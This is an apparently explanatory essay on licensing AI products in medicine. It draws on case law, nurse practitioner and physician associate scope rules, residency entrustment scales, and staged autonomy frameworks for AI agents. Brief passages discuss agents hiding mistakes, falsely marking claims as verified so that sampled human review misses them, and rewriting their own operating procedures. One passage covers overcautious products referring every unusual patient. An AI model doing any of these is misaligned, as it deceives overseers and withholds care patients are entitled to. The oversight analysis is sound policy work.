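If a doctor wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together, the error reaches her own patients, but the same error in a model reaches every patient whose clinic uses it, on the same day. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory that when many institutions use one model, their errors become perfectly correlated and they lose the benefit of having different decision-makers.

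Suppose 1,000 doctors each renew 100 prescriptions a day and make one harmful error per thousand renewals. Together they make about 100 errors a day. If their errors are independent, even the worst day of the year will have only about 130.

Now suppose a single AI product handles the same 100,000 renewals. It normally makes 50 errors a day, but once a year a faulty update makes it mishandle a common group of drugs, causing 18,250 extra errors before the company withdraws the update that night. Over the year, the doctors and the product each make 36,500 errors, an average of 100 a day. The product makes fewer errors than the doctors on 364 days, but on the remaining day it harms about 18,300 people.

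Hospitals can absorb 130 poisonings spread across a country much more easily than 18,300. A regulator therefore needs more than an average error rate to decide whether to license a widely used product. It also needs to limit how many patients a new version can reach at first. If the company had sent the faulty update to only 1 per cent of clinics for the first day, the update would have caused about 180 extra errors instead of 18,250.

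Real doctors are less independent than the example assumes, since thousands of them may follow the same mistaken guideline. The worst AI fault also doesn't have to be dramatic. A flaw that harms one patient in 10,000 would harm ten people a day in this example. A team that checked a random 1 per cent of renewals would take ten days on average to see the first case, by which time the product would have harmed about 100 people.

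Each hospital may have good reason to buy the most accurate product even if the country would be safer with several. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes how a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and yet leave society worse off than a set of noisier, independent judges. Buying from a second developer may not restore much independence. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites evidence, mainly from preprints, that AI judges from different model families share errors. A regulator would want to test competing products on the same difficult cases before counting them as backups for each other.

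Using many copies of one AI product also makes evidence easier to gather. To show with 95 per cent confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 10,000, an assessor needs about 30,000 consecutive cases without a serious error. A doctor handling 100 renewals a day would need 300 working days to reach that number, while the AI product would reach it within its first day. All clinics add to the same record, so a rural clinic with few patients can benefit from evidence gathered elsewhere. However, a single day's cases are weak evidence of how the product will perform during a winter flu season, or how next month's version will perform.

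A correction also reaches every copy at once. No medical board can retrain 1,000 doctors overnight, and some would forget the lesson. But the correction is itself an update, and it could cause another widespread fault if the company rushes it out without a leakage test.

### The standard for a learner

A product with limited permission resembles a trainee, and English law mostly refuses to judge human trainees more gently than qualified people. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver injured the friend who was teaching her. The Court of Appeal held that she owed him the same standard of care as a qualified driver owes to passengers and other road users.

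From 1986, a learner driver in Australia owed a supervising passenger only the care expected of an inexperienced driver. The High Court abandoned this lower standard in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008), a case where the supervisor had suffered injuries worth A$9.6 million. Chief Justice Gleeson observed that four judges in the courts below had applied the standard to the same accident and reached four different results. They had to separate the driver's mistakes due to inexperience from those due to carelessness, and nobody could do so reliably.

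A court would have the same difficulty deciding how well a "reasonable level-two AI system" would perform, and it would have less experience to draw on, since most people have at least some idea of how a learner drives. Patients also have a stronger claim than the supervisors in these cases, because a supervisor knowingly takes on a learner and can tell them to brake, while a patient usually cannot supervise anyone.

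English courts judge junior doctors by the standard of the post they fill, whatever their own experience. The Court of Appeal set out this rule in 1986 in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*. A junior doctor treating a premature baby had put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave misleadingly low oxygen readings. A senior registrar, who was more experienced, then made the same mistake. The court cleared the junior, who had asked the registrar to check his work, and found the registrar negligent. The House of Lords ruled against the family on causation in 1988, but later courts have kept the rule.

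A junior need not know everything a consultant knows, but a registrar who performs an operation that a consultant would normally do must meet the consultant's standard (clinicalnegligence.blog, 2017). Some skills are required in every post. In a 2017 case, a junior doctor examined a feverish one-year-old at 5.20 in the morning and did not find out that the child's eyes had been rolling. The child had meningitis and suffered brain damage. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *What can reasonably be expected of junior doctors* (2017), the Court of Appeal found the doctor negligent because even a junior should have learned why the parents had come to hospital in the middle of the night.

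American courts are less consistent. *When Are Residents Treated as Doctors Under the Law?* (Schleiter, 2009) describes an Ohio case in which a first-year resident left glass in a patient's shoulder and the court judged him by the skill of other first-year residents. An Indiana court later held two first-year residents to the standard of fully licensed physicians. One Pennsylvania decision held an orthopaedic resident to a specialist's standard, and another set the standard between a general practitioner's and a specialist's. Since the early 1980s, courts have tended to treat residents as full physicians. Rhode Island's supreme court has also held them to the same standard as attending physicians, according to CRICO's *Standards for Residents Same as Senior Physicians*.

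In *Standard of Care for Residents and Other Medical School Graduates in Training*, King (2006) proposes a compromise in which residents who fully disclosed their training and experience would be judged by the standard for their stage. Those who hid it would lose that protection, and licensed residents would always have to perform at least as well as a general practitioner. King supports this leniency because future patients need doctors who have learned by treating present ones.

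That reason is weak for AI, since deployed models usually don't learn by practising, and developers can train new ones on old records and simulated patients without endangering anyone. A company could also easily meet a disclosure requirement by putting "this system is still in training" on a screen that patients tap through, and so be held to a lower standard for millions of visits.

A limited licence should therefore restrict which tasks a product may do without changing the standard for each task. A product licensed only to renew blood-pressure drugs need not be able to treat cancer, but it should renew those drugs as carefully as a competent clinician would, including by asking about new symptoms. Like the junior in *Wilsher*, a limited product can meet the full standard by recognising a doubtful case and handing it to someone more skilled.

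Courts would still have to decide whose care to examine. If they looked at the engineering, a patient would have to prove that somebody wrote or tested the software carelessly, and the company would hold most of the evidence. It would be simpler to compare the product's decision with what a competent clinician would have done. The learner-driver cases support this approach, because the courts judged the driving and ignored the driver's state of mind. The drawback is that companies would be liable for some faults that no reasonable test could have found, but they can insure against those faults far more easily than patients can.

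### Liability that moves with autonomy

Bressman's scheme would shift liability from clinicians and institutions to developers as autonomy increased. This makes sense for clinicians. A doctor who approves every renewal has a chance to stop a bad one, but if she later checks only one in a hundred, holding her liable for the other ninety-nine would punish her for errors she never saw.

A product's level of autonomy is a poor guide to who caused an injury. A product working alone may harm someone because the clinic's database sent it last year's kidney results. A closely supervised product may make so many plausible mistakes that no reviewer could catch them all, and the company behind it then deserves much of the blame, even under a restricted licence. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, notes that an English hospital trust is liable if it puts a doctor in a position they lack the skills for. By the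 same reasoning, a hospital that gave an AI product work outside its licence should be liable, whatever the product's level of autonomy.

A better rule would make the named company liable to the patient from the first supervised case. Only the clinician's share of liability would shrink as she reviewed less, while hospitals would stay liable for their own data and for misusing the product. The company's liability would then not jump when its system was promoted, so it would not have that reason to avoid promotion.

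### Sanctions that a company would feel

Malpractice law is meant to compensate victims and deter bad care. King reports that residents were named in 22 per cent of malpractice claims between 1994 and 2003 at an insurer covering several teaching hospitals, so even trainees have reason to worry about being sued. With AI, any deterrent has to work on the people who decide what to build, test and release, because suspending a model does not make the next version more careful.

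Money will influence those people only if the company expects to pay for most of the harm it does. Suppose a fault would injure 100 patients at a cost of $200,000 each, and testing to find it in advance would cost $5 million. The tests are worthwhile, because the injuries would cost $20 million. But if only one injured patient in ten sues successfully, the company expects to pay $2 million and saves money by skipping the tests. A regulator could correct this with larger penalties or by finding the other 90 patients. Finding them is easier with AI than with doctors if the licence requires the company to keep complete logs and share them.

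The company must also be able to pay. Otherwise, a start-up with one product and few assets might risk a hasty release, knowing that bankruptcy limits its losses. The Idaho bill's minimum bond of $50,000 would have covered less than 1 per cent of the damages in *Imbree*. Compulsory insurance fills most of that gap, as it does for drivers, but it also weakens the incentive to be careful unless insurers charge careless companies more.

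Revoking a licence also threatens a company's future income, which could worry it more than a fine. The threat is believable only if a regulator could carry it out. Revoking the licence of a base model used in thousands of clinics would stop care for patients, so its developer would expect officials to hesitate. A regulator could withdraw one assembled product, or one version of it, with much less disruption. The public record of the sanction should name the company and the base model as well as the product, so that nobody can escape it by relaunching under a new name.

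Well-designed penalties could thus give a company strong reasons to test updates, release them gradually and program the product to escalate doubtful cases. They work less well in situations nobody foresaw. A tired doctor may recheck an odd prescription because she fears the consequences of being wrong or cares about the patient, but a product will do so only if its developers have managed to train or program that caution into it. Fear of liability could also make developers too cautious, so that the product refers every slightly unusual patient to a doctor and relieves no shortage.

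A regulator could restore some personal responsibility by requiring a licensed physician at the company to approve each release, with her own licence at risk if she approves one carelessly. She would need access to the test results and the authority to stop a release, because otherwise she would be there only to take the blame for decisions she could not assess or prevent.

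## Deciding which tasks the licence permits

Once a licensing body has settled which product holds the licence, it has to specify what the product may do. American states have argued for decades over what to permit nurse practitioners to do, who do much of the same work as physicians but train for less time. The United States had about 376,000 nurse practitioners in January 2026, according to KFF's *Total Number of Nurse Practitioners* (2026).

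### Three kinds of state

AANP's *State Practice Environment* sorts the states into three groups. Under *full practice*, nurse practitioners may diagnose, order tests, treat and prescribe under the authority of the state nursing board alone. Under *reduced practice*, the law limits at least one of these activities or where it may take place, or requires a career-long collaboration agreement with another health provider. Under *restricted practice*, another provider must supervise nurse practitioners, delegate to them or manage their team throughout their careers.

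Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) lists 27 states plus Washington, D.C., as full practice, 12 states as reduced and 11 as restricted. Its list predates a Wisconsin law that took effect in September. *NP Full Practice Authority in 2026* (2026), from the insurer CM&F Group, counts about 30 full-practice states because it uses looser criteria. For example, Oklahoma lets experienced nurse practitioners prescribe without a physician's signature, but the American Association of Nurse Practitioners still classes it as restricted.

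The labels depend on the word "career-long", so they are a rough guide to what a particular nurse may do. New York counts as a full-practice state even though new nurse practitioners there must collaborate with a physician for their first 3,600 hours. California counts as restricted, yet it has a route to complete independence.

### California's two steps

Most nurse practitioners in California work under "standardized procedures", written protocols agreed with physicians. A 2020 law, AB 890, created two certificates that let nurse practitioners work without them, each named after its section number in the state code.

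The California Business and Professions Code's *Section 2837.103* (2024) allows a nurse practitioner known as a "103 NP" to diagnose, order tests and prescribe, including controlled drugs, without protocols, but only in a clinic, hospital, group practice or similar organisation where at least one physician also works. To become a 103 NP, a nurse must pass a national exam, hold national certification and complete a "transition to practice" in California of 4,600 hours or three full-time years.

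After three more years in good standing, a nurse with a graduate degree can become a "104 NP" and open her own practice. The California Business and Professions Code's *Section 2837.104* (2024) gives her exactly the same list of functions as before, so the promotion changes only where she may perform them. In return it sets out when she must consult a physician:

- in an emergency, once she has begun to stabilise the patient
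- when a problem is not resolving as she expected
- when the history, examination or lab results don't fit together
- when the patient asks

She also needs a plan for referring patients with rare conditions or illnesses that don't match the usual pattern.

Few nurses have taken this route. In February 2026, about 2,700 of the state's 45,540 nurse practitioners had 103 status, according to the California Board of Registered Nursing's *Nursing Practice Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026). Some employers don't let nurses use their 103 status, which also stops them gaining the experience they need for 104 status. By late April, the board had approved 54 of 170 applications for 104 status and was still considering 82.

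The 4,600 hours measure how long a nurse has worked but reveal very little about how well. The clinician who signs for them does not have to check her competence or share her specialty, and is immune from liability unless the statement is fraudulent. In the California Board of Registered Nursing's *Nurse Practitioner Advisory Committee Meeting Materials* (2026), committee member Betha Schnelle compares this arrangement to past abuses in intravenous hydration clinics, where physicians took money to attest to hours they had not really overseen. The board's executive officer, Loretta Melby, advised against new rules because she had seen no evidence of a danger to the public. No 103 NP had faced discipline by September 2025, but discipline is a slow and insensitive measure of safety, and the board sanctions only one or two in every thousand nurse practitioners a year.

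Other states set quite different requirements. New Jersey now requires more than 5,000 hours and Oklahoma 6,240, according to CM&F Group. Maine required two years until it repealed the rule this year, according to The Maine Wire's *Maine unanimously repeals two year supervisory period for new nurse practitioners* (2026). Wisconsin requires 3,840 hours as a registered nurse and then another 3,840 in an advanced role with a physician or dentist available.

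Bargaining and federal money explain some of this variety. According to *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* (Reynolds, 2026), the governor vetoed two earlier bills. The version he signed had a longer supervised period and a limit on invasive pain treatment, and the state medical society dropped its opposition after those changes. A speaker in a talk published by the national council of nursing boards (NCSBN, 2026) explains that a federal rural health funding programme scored states partly on whether they had widened these practitioners' scope. An AI regulator that copied any of these thresholds would be copying a political compromise.

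A state licence also sets only the outer limit of what a nurse may do. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, pays for most nurse practitioners' services only if they collaborate with a physician, and Wisconsin employers can still require a collaboration agreement. In practice, a nurse can do only what the state, the insurer and the employer all allow, and the same would be true of an AI product.

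### Clinics and emergency rooms

The best-known trial is by Mundinger and colleagues (2000), *Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians*. They recruited adults with no regular doctor who had visited an emergency room or urgent care centre at a New York hospital, and randomly assigned 1,316 of them to follow-up care from either nurse practitioners or physicians. The trial involved seven nurse practitioners in one clinic and 17 physicians in four others. The nurses could prescribe and admit patients to hospital, and had the same productivity requirements as the physicians, according to Medical Economics.

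After six months, the two groups of patients did equally well on asthma and diabetes. Patients with high blood pressure had slightly lower diastolic readings if they saw a nurse. California Healthline reported the American Medical Association's objection that the trial covered a "narrow population", mostly healthy, middle-aged Hispanic women on Medicaid. In an editorial in the same issue of JAMA, the internist Harold Sox called the evidence that the two professions were interchangeable "far from convincing", according to FPM's *Monitor* (2000).

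Later trials mostly had similar results to Mundinger's. *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 18 randomised trials for Cochrane, which pools medical evidence. According to the summary in Oxford Health's *What is the impact when nurses substitute for GPs?*, nurses' patients probably did as well as doctors' patients or better with conditions such as heart disease, diabetes and high blood pressure, and were probably slightly more satisfied. Nurses probably had longer consultations, and ordered about as many tests and drugs as doctors. The reviewers had low to moderate confidence in these findings. They looked only at primary care, and the review's earlier version, *Substitution of doctors by nurses in primary care*, excluded accident and emergency services.

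Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, got a different answer when they studied those services using records of more than a million visits to 44 emergency departments. The departments were run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which had let nurse practitioners work without physician supervision since the end of 2016. Chan and Chen used differences in staffing to compare the two professions, because emergency departments tend to send harder cases to physicians and a simple comparison would have been misleading. A patient who arrives when more nurse practitioners are on duty is more likely to see one, for reasons that have little to do with how ill the patient is.

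On average, nurse practitioners kept patients 11 per cent longer and raised preventable hospital admissions in the next 30 days by 20 per cent. The gap was wider for complicated patients.

These findings can all be true because the studies covered different kinds of work. Mundinger's patients needed regular management of known conditions, and a clinician who made a mistake at one visit could correct it at the next. An emergency room clinician has to work out what is wrong in a single visit, often with a patient they have never met. The studies also measured different outcomes. Blood pressure after six months mostly reflects steady care, while an avoidable admission may reflect a missed diagnosis.

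Mundinger's trial was also too small to detect rare harms. If 1 per cent of physicians' patients had an avoidable admission and the rate were a fifth higher for nurse practitioners, the 806 patients assigned to nurse practitioners would have fewer than two extra admissions.

For a regulator, Chan and Chen's most useful result is that performance varied more within each profession than it differed on average between the two. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperformed a randomly chosen physician 38 per cent of the time. A rule that reserves hard cases for physicians therefore picks the better clinician in 62 per cent of such pairs, compared with 50 per cent for choosing at random. States use titles anyway because they are easy to check, and one person may need years to see enough patients for a reliable score. Identical copies of an AI product accumulate cases much faster, so a regulator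 has less reason to rely on a label such as "medical-grade AI" or on the developer's reputation.

### A scope that spread too far

Physician associates in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) train for less time than doctors, and examine and treat patients under a doctor's supervision. By 2025 more than 3,500 were working. According to the Morning Star, the previous government had planned to train 12,000 more physician and anaesthesia associates. But patients had died after associates misdiagnosed them, and the health secretary asked Gillian Leng, president of the Royal Society of Medicine, to review both roles.

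Leng found that the NHS had introduced associate roles without a national plan for fitting them into existing teams (Healthcare Management, *No 'convincing evidence' to abolish PAs and AAs, concludes review*). Employers had used associates to fill posts designed for doctors. The Medical Republic's *Review backs narrowed scope for UK physician associates* reports that published research made no compelling case that associates were either safe or unsafe. Leng also drew on a survey of 8,558 frontline staff, patient focus groups and visits. *The Leng review* concedes that the data gave "only a patchy overview" but argues that the NHS could not wait for better research.

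Leng recommended renaming physician associates "physician assistants" and keeping them away from "undifferentiated" patients, meaning those whose problem nobody has yet assessed. They could see adults with minor ailments after triage. New associates would spend two years in hospitals before working in GP surgeries or mental health trusts. The government accepted all 18 recommendations. SSLMCs' *The Leng Review*, a briefing from local committees that represent GPs, reports that the government asked NHS organisations to withdraw associates immediately from emergency and primary care roles that involved triage or undifferentiated patients.

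The evidence for narrowing the role was weak, and American states have since widened a very similar one. In 2026 Virginia let physician assistants practise independently after three years of full-time work in their specialty, according to the AMA's *April 24, 2026: State Advocacy Update*. But the NHS had put itself in a bad position by letting the role grow before collecting the data that could have settled the argument. By the time anyone asked whether associates were safe, employers had planned rotas around them and thousands of people had made careers in the role.

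Leng's distinction between assessed and unassessed patients is a good one for AI, and it fits the nurse practitioner studies. A product that renews a prescription starts from a clinician's diagnosis. If the patient mentions a new chest pain, the product is dealing with a problem that no clinician has assessed, even though the conversation and the drug are the same. A list of permitted drugs, such as the one in Utah's prescribing pilot, does not capture this difference by itself.

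### Why an exam predicts less about AI

People who have mastered a difficult skill usually have the simpler ones too. A medical student who can explain how the kidneys clear a drug can almost certainly also read the date on a lab report and notice that she has been handed the wrong patient's file. Examiners don't test these simpler skills because anyone who passes the hard part has them.

An AI's competence varies much more from task to task than a person's does. OpenAI (2026) estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. A human engineer who was good at one of these jobs would usually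 be passable at the other.

An average success rate hides these differences between tasks. If OpenAI let its agents work freely on all research tasks because their 46 per cent average exceeded some threshold, it would let them write serving code that failed three times in four. If it required an average of 60 per cent, it would forbid monitoring work that they do fairly well. Even the task-level figures may overstate the agents' ability, since researchers probably delegate the tasks that they expect an agent to manage.

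Regulators can still use exams to screen out weak products, because a model that beats another on one hard test usually beats it on many. Bergman's plan does something similar. According to Penn LDI, a system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialty exam. Those scores would take a human graduate a long way towards a licence for the whole of medicine, but the system in Bergman's example could take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician, even after its supervised period.

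Nurse practitioner law also relies on people knowing their limits. California requires a 104 NP to practise only "within the limits of their knowledge and experience", which leaves much of the boundary to the nurse's judgment. A regulator should not give an AI product the same discretion without testing whether it can recognise cases it should leave to someone else. That skill is separate from knowing how to treat a case, and an exam made up of answerable questions does not measure it.

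Testers could mix out-of-scope cases with ordinary ones and count how many the product hands over. They could base the out-of-scope cases on California's consultation rules. Some of these rules are easy to turn into software, such as fetching a doctor when the patient asks for one. A problem that "is not resolving" could be defined as blood pressure still above target after two renewals. Findings that don't fit together are the hardest to specify and probably the most important, because a product that has misinterpreted the case may fail to detect the inconsistency.

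### Writing the list

A physician's licence covers all of medicine, and she is expected to decline what she cannot do. An AI licence should instead list the permitted tasks and forbid everything else. A general model will attempt nearly anything a user types, so any task the licence didn't mention would in effect be permitted. Each entry should specify the task, the patients, the setting and the data the product must have. The table shows a sample entry for renewing blood-pressure drugs, with invented limits, beside the nearest rule for nurses.

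| Part of the entry | Renewing blood-pressure drugs | Nearest rule for nurse practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Same drug and same dose; no new prescriptions | Wisconsin nurses using invasive pain techniques must work with a pain physician, with exceptions for hospital practice |
| Patients | Adults under 75 who are not pregnant and have no kidney disease | A 104 NP certified in paediatrics may not treat adults |
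| Data | A kidney test and blood-pressure reading from the past year, and a full list of current drugs | A Californian nurse must examine a patient before certifying a disability |
| Setting | Clinics with a records system the company has tested and a clinician available the same day | A 103 NP works only where a physician also practises |

Regulators restrict the setting when they keep driverless cars off freeways. The Cicero Institute's grid sets autonomy levels by the severity of the patient's condition. It covers part of the first two rows and leaves the director to decide on data and setting.

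Data access needs its own row because rules for human professionals mostly leave it unstated. A nurse who lacks a kidney result can order the test or ring the laboratory. An AI product may have no way to do either, and it can write an equally confident answer with or without the result. The licence should therefore require the product to stop when a listed item is missing. More access can also widen what a product does, even when its task stays the same. A renewal system that is given access to doctors' notes will start acting on information that nobody included in its tests.

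Software outside the model can enforce much of this. A few lines of ordinary code can compare a drug with the permitted list or check a patient's age, and the model cannot override them. This is an advantage over human licensing, where a board usually learns of a breach only after someone complains. Code is much less useful for conditions that depend on interpreting text, such as whether "a bit breathless lately" counts as a new symptom.

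Closed lists have two drawbacks. The first is that they can exclude many patients, because patients seldom have a single, simple problem and each limit in an entry rules out more of them. If each of an entry's four parts admits 80 per cent of patients, and the parts are unrelated, only 41 per cent qualify. A cautious regulator could easily write a scope that is safe but too narrow to relieve any shortage. The second is that the list will go out of date quickly. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 23 per cent in March, half its October rate.

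Kleiner and colleagues found that restrictions on nurse practitioners raised the price of children's check-ups without any measurable gain in safety. Such rules hold back people whose competence is already fairly well established, whereas an AI product's competence at an untested task is unknown until someone tests it. Once the evidence exists, the regulator should promptly add the task to the closed list, or the list will come to protect incumbents in the way economists criticise.

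### How scope creep shows

Scope creep happens when a licence holder's work spreads beyond what anyone examined, often in steps too small to prompt a decision. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warns that in her experience people approve one use of AI and soon have far more of it than they planned. By June, Utah had already allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs.

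An approval like that is at least a public decision, and critics can ask what evidence supports it. A good record with low-risk drugs would be poor evidence for allowing psychiatric ones, especially if a different company built the product. Scope creep is harder to spot when no one formally approves it. A clinic that loses a doctor might let the renewal system cover her patients, much as NHS employers put associates into doctors' posts. Or sicker people may start using the system because they hear it is quick.

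A change in the mix of patients can do considerable harm on its own. Suppose a product makes errors in 0.5 per cent of simple cases and 5 per cent of complicated ones. If complicated cases grow from 2 to 20 per cent of its work, its overall error rate rises from about 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, although the product is as good as before. A regulator who tracked the mix of patients would see the cause before the injuries accumulated, whereas one who watched only the overall rate might blame the latest update.

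The most useful check is a monthly comparison of the mix of patients' ages, diagnoses and severity with the mix in the cases on which the product was licensed. Comparing with the previous month would miss a slow drift. A falling escalation rate is another sign if no update from the company explains it, because the product may be keeping cases it used to hand over. New data connections and shifts with no clinician on the rota are easier to check because both leave records.

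Incident reports also need to identify who or what did the work. Leng's last recommendation, listed in Clinical Services Journal's *Government accepts PA review recommendations*, was that safety systems should routinely record the staff group involved. For AI, the equivalent would be the product, its version and the licence entry it was using. Without those details, a hospital could be unable to connect a cluster of bad renewals.

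An expiry date can force someone to review a permission. New York temporarily allows experienced nurse practitioners to work without a written physician agreement. In May 2026, about a month before this permission would have lapsed, the governor extended it until July 2030, according to Dermatology Times' *New York Extends Nurse Practitioner Independent Practice Authority Through 2030* (2026). Because the same date applied to everyone, letting it pass would have pushed thousands of nurses back into agreements at once, so legislators were under heavy pressure to renew the permission regardless of the evidence. An AI licence could give each entry its own date. A regulator who doubted the product's work with older patients could then let that entry lapse and still renew the clinic's other entries.

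## Setting the steps of supervision

A list of permitted tasks does not specify how closely someone should check each one. A newly licensed product might renew blood-pressure prescriptions only after a doctor approves each renewal, and a year later it might renew them on its own while a doctor reviews one in fifty. Medical residency programs have long loosened supervision in this way, and several groups have now published similar staged schemes for AI agents.

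### Presence, availability and review

The ACGME names three stages of residency supervision. Under *direct supervision*, the senior physician is present or watching live. Under *indirect supervision*, she is immediately available but not watching. Under *oversight*, she reviews the work afterwards.

A resident may work under oversight with one patient and under direct supervision with a sicker one. Programmes must set guidelines for when a resident has to contact a senior doctor, and each resident must know the limits of her authority.

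Hospitals also need supervision rules they can use to schedule staff. A template from LSU GME, a residency training office in Louisiana, has a grid for each setting, such as clinics and operating rooms, with a row for each year of training and a column for each kind of supervision. A completed grid is easy to follow, but it treats all residents in the same year alike.

In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed a finer unit, the *entrustable professional activity*, a piece of work that a supervisor can hand over as a whole, such as discharging a patient. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* contrasts these activities with competencies, which describe a person's qualities. Discharging a patient draws on several competencies, including knowledge of drugs and the ability to explain things clearly. American paediatrics has 17 entrustable professional activities.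 *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States* followed 15 residency programmes whose committees gave each resident a supervision level for individual activities.

A full description of an activity looks much like an entry in an AI licence. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* gives occupational therapists a description of health education in eight parts, including the activity's limits, the risks if the trainee fails, the evidence needed for entrustment and an expiry date.

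### A lumbar puncture at five levels

Medical educators most often use a scale of five levels. In a lumbar puncture, a doctor passes a needle between two bones of the lower back to collect fluid from around the nerves. A trainee would move up the scale like this:

1. She watches and does not touch the needle.
2. She performs the puncture with a supervisor beside her, who guides her and can take over.
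3. She performs it alone, and the supervisor comes quickly if she calls.
4. She performs it at night, and the supervisor hears about it in the morning.
5. She supervises a more junior trainee.

Levels 2, 3 and 4 correspond roughly to direct supervision, indirect supervision and oversight. Versions of the scale differ at the top. In the paediatric study, level 5 means working without supervision.

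A trainee may need to go back to closer supervision for a difficult patient. A resident who normally works at level 3 might need a supervisor beside her if the patient takes blood thinners, because bleeding near the spine can damage the nerves. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a medical student interviewing a patient with a cough. A supervisor might be content to hear a summary afterwards if the patient is a 29-year-old woman, but might want to be in the room if the patient is a 49-year-old man who also has chest pain.

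A supervisor can check a discharge plan while the patient is still in bed, but nobody can approve a lumbar puncture after the needle has gone in. The five-level scale has no separate step for this kind of check. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* describes a finer scale, for radiation technologists in Taiwan, with three forms of indirect supervision: the supervisor checks every item, only key items, or key items if needed. Most AI work is more like the discharge plan than the puncture, so an AI scheme needs these finer steps.

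Supervisors often use the scale less carefully than its designers intended. According to *It does not have to be either or!*, they usually decide without a comprehensive, structured observation, and staffing needs often influence the decision. For example, a resident may get more freedom on a busy night because everyone else is occupied. Some assessment forms are designed to prevent this. The form in *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* requires supervisors to state whether they directly observed the student with patients, and then how closely they would supervise the student's next encounter. Someone reviewing an AI's work could answer similar questions: "Did you open the patient's record?" and "Would you let the next hundred renewals go out unread?"

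### Why supervisors care about honesty

*The Ingredients of a Rich Entrustment Decision* (ten Cate and Chen, 2020) lists capability as only one of five qualities that supervisors should consider before they entrust a task. The others are agency (initiative and confidence in the work), reliability, integrity, and humility, which includes knowing one's limits and asking for help.

These qualities matter more as supervision loosens. At level 2 the supervisor can see when the trainee's needle is in the wrong place. At level 3 she finds out only if the trainee calls, and at level 4 only if the trainee reports it honestly the next morning. A skilful resident who hides mistakes is therefore dangerous at level 4, even though the same resident is safe at level 2.

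*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that professional controls do not transfer directly to AI, because agents have no inherent sense of professional responsibility and do not respond to career incentives or penalties as people do. Engineers can partly compensate by giving an agent the same case a hundred times to test its reliability, and by logging every record it opens and every action it takes so that a supervisor relies less on the agent's own account.

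Humility is harder to replace. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the AI developer's programming agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests some ability to recognise uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. For a prescribing product, the important figure is how often it fails to stop when it should, and counting its questions does not measure that.

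### Ladders for AI agents

Feng and colleagues' five levels describe each step, from the user as operator to the user as observer, but include no rule for moving up. Several proposals from 2026 add such a rule.

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, sets out the most detailed steps. It names its four levels after jobs. An Intern agent reads data and reports on it but changes nothing. A Junior agent recommends actions, and a person approves each one. A Senior agent acts within set limits and notifies people afterwards. A Principal agent works alone in its domain and escalates unusual cases.

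To move up, an agent has to pass five "gates": performance, security checks, business value, a clean incident record and sign-off by named people. It must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior, so it could become a Principal after 14 weeks. A paediatric residency takes three years. An agent gets through cases much faster than a resident, but if it spent those 14 weeks in summer, it would still miss the winter flu season.

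The framework is voluntary. Its creator, Josh Woodruff, runs a company that offers training and help with implementing it, and has agreed to hand its stewardship to the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that the Alliance launched. In June the Alliance released *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), which builds the framework into its broader guidance. The only evidence given that the framework works is a story about a hospital-sector IT team whose agent reached the Junior level, where people accepted more than 95 per cent of its recommendations unchanged.

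The Alliance promotes an agent as a whole, whereas entrustment applies to one activity at a time. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) is closer to residency because it gives each skill its own level. During the same call, a sales agent might assess potential customers without approval but only draft contract terms. The four levels are "shadow" (drafts only), "assist" (a person approves each action), "autonomous-sampled" (a person checks a sample afterwards) and "full". The agent cannot edit its own level, and some actions, such as large refunds, always need approval. The design does not specify how results should move a skill from one level to the next.

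*Soei* (2026) proposes what evidence each step should require in programming. For example, an agent may edit code without step-by-step approval only if it has verified or openly flagged every claim about its work. The human then reviews only the unverified and disputed claims. This saves time, but the human relies on the flags and would miss a false claim marked as verified.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out five levels, with nicknames running from "hands on" to "mind off". It expects most agents to stay within the first three, where a person can still watch, interrupt and reverse their work.

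The table matches the residency steps to the AI ladders. It adds the step for checking work before it takes effect, which comes from the finer scale.

| Trainee's step | Nearest step for an AI agent | Nearest user role in the levels by Feng and colleagues | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches only | Observe-only stage in Weber and Taneja's design | No match | Recording consultations raises problems of consent and confidentiality |
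| Works with the supervisor present | No match in the Cloud Security Alliance's levels | Collaborator, who can take over | An agent may finish before anyone could step in |
| Supervisor checks everything before it takes effect | Junior; "assist" | Operator, in part | No match for hands-on procedures |
| Supervisor comes when called | No separate level | Consultant or approver | The agent must recognise when to call |
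| Supervisor reviews afterwards | Senior; "autonomous-sampled" | Observer, in part | With sampling, nobody looks at most cases again |
| Works without supervision | Principal; "full" | Observer | A doctor becomes personally answerable; an agent does not |
| Supervises juniors | No match | No match | In *Soei*, agents run sub-agents before they may work unattended |

The top level for network-repair agents in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) lets an agent revise its own operating procedures according to results, but no step in residency allows a trainee to rewrite the rules she works under. A licensing body should treat this as a product change that needs testing, not as a reward for good work.

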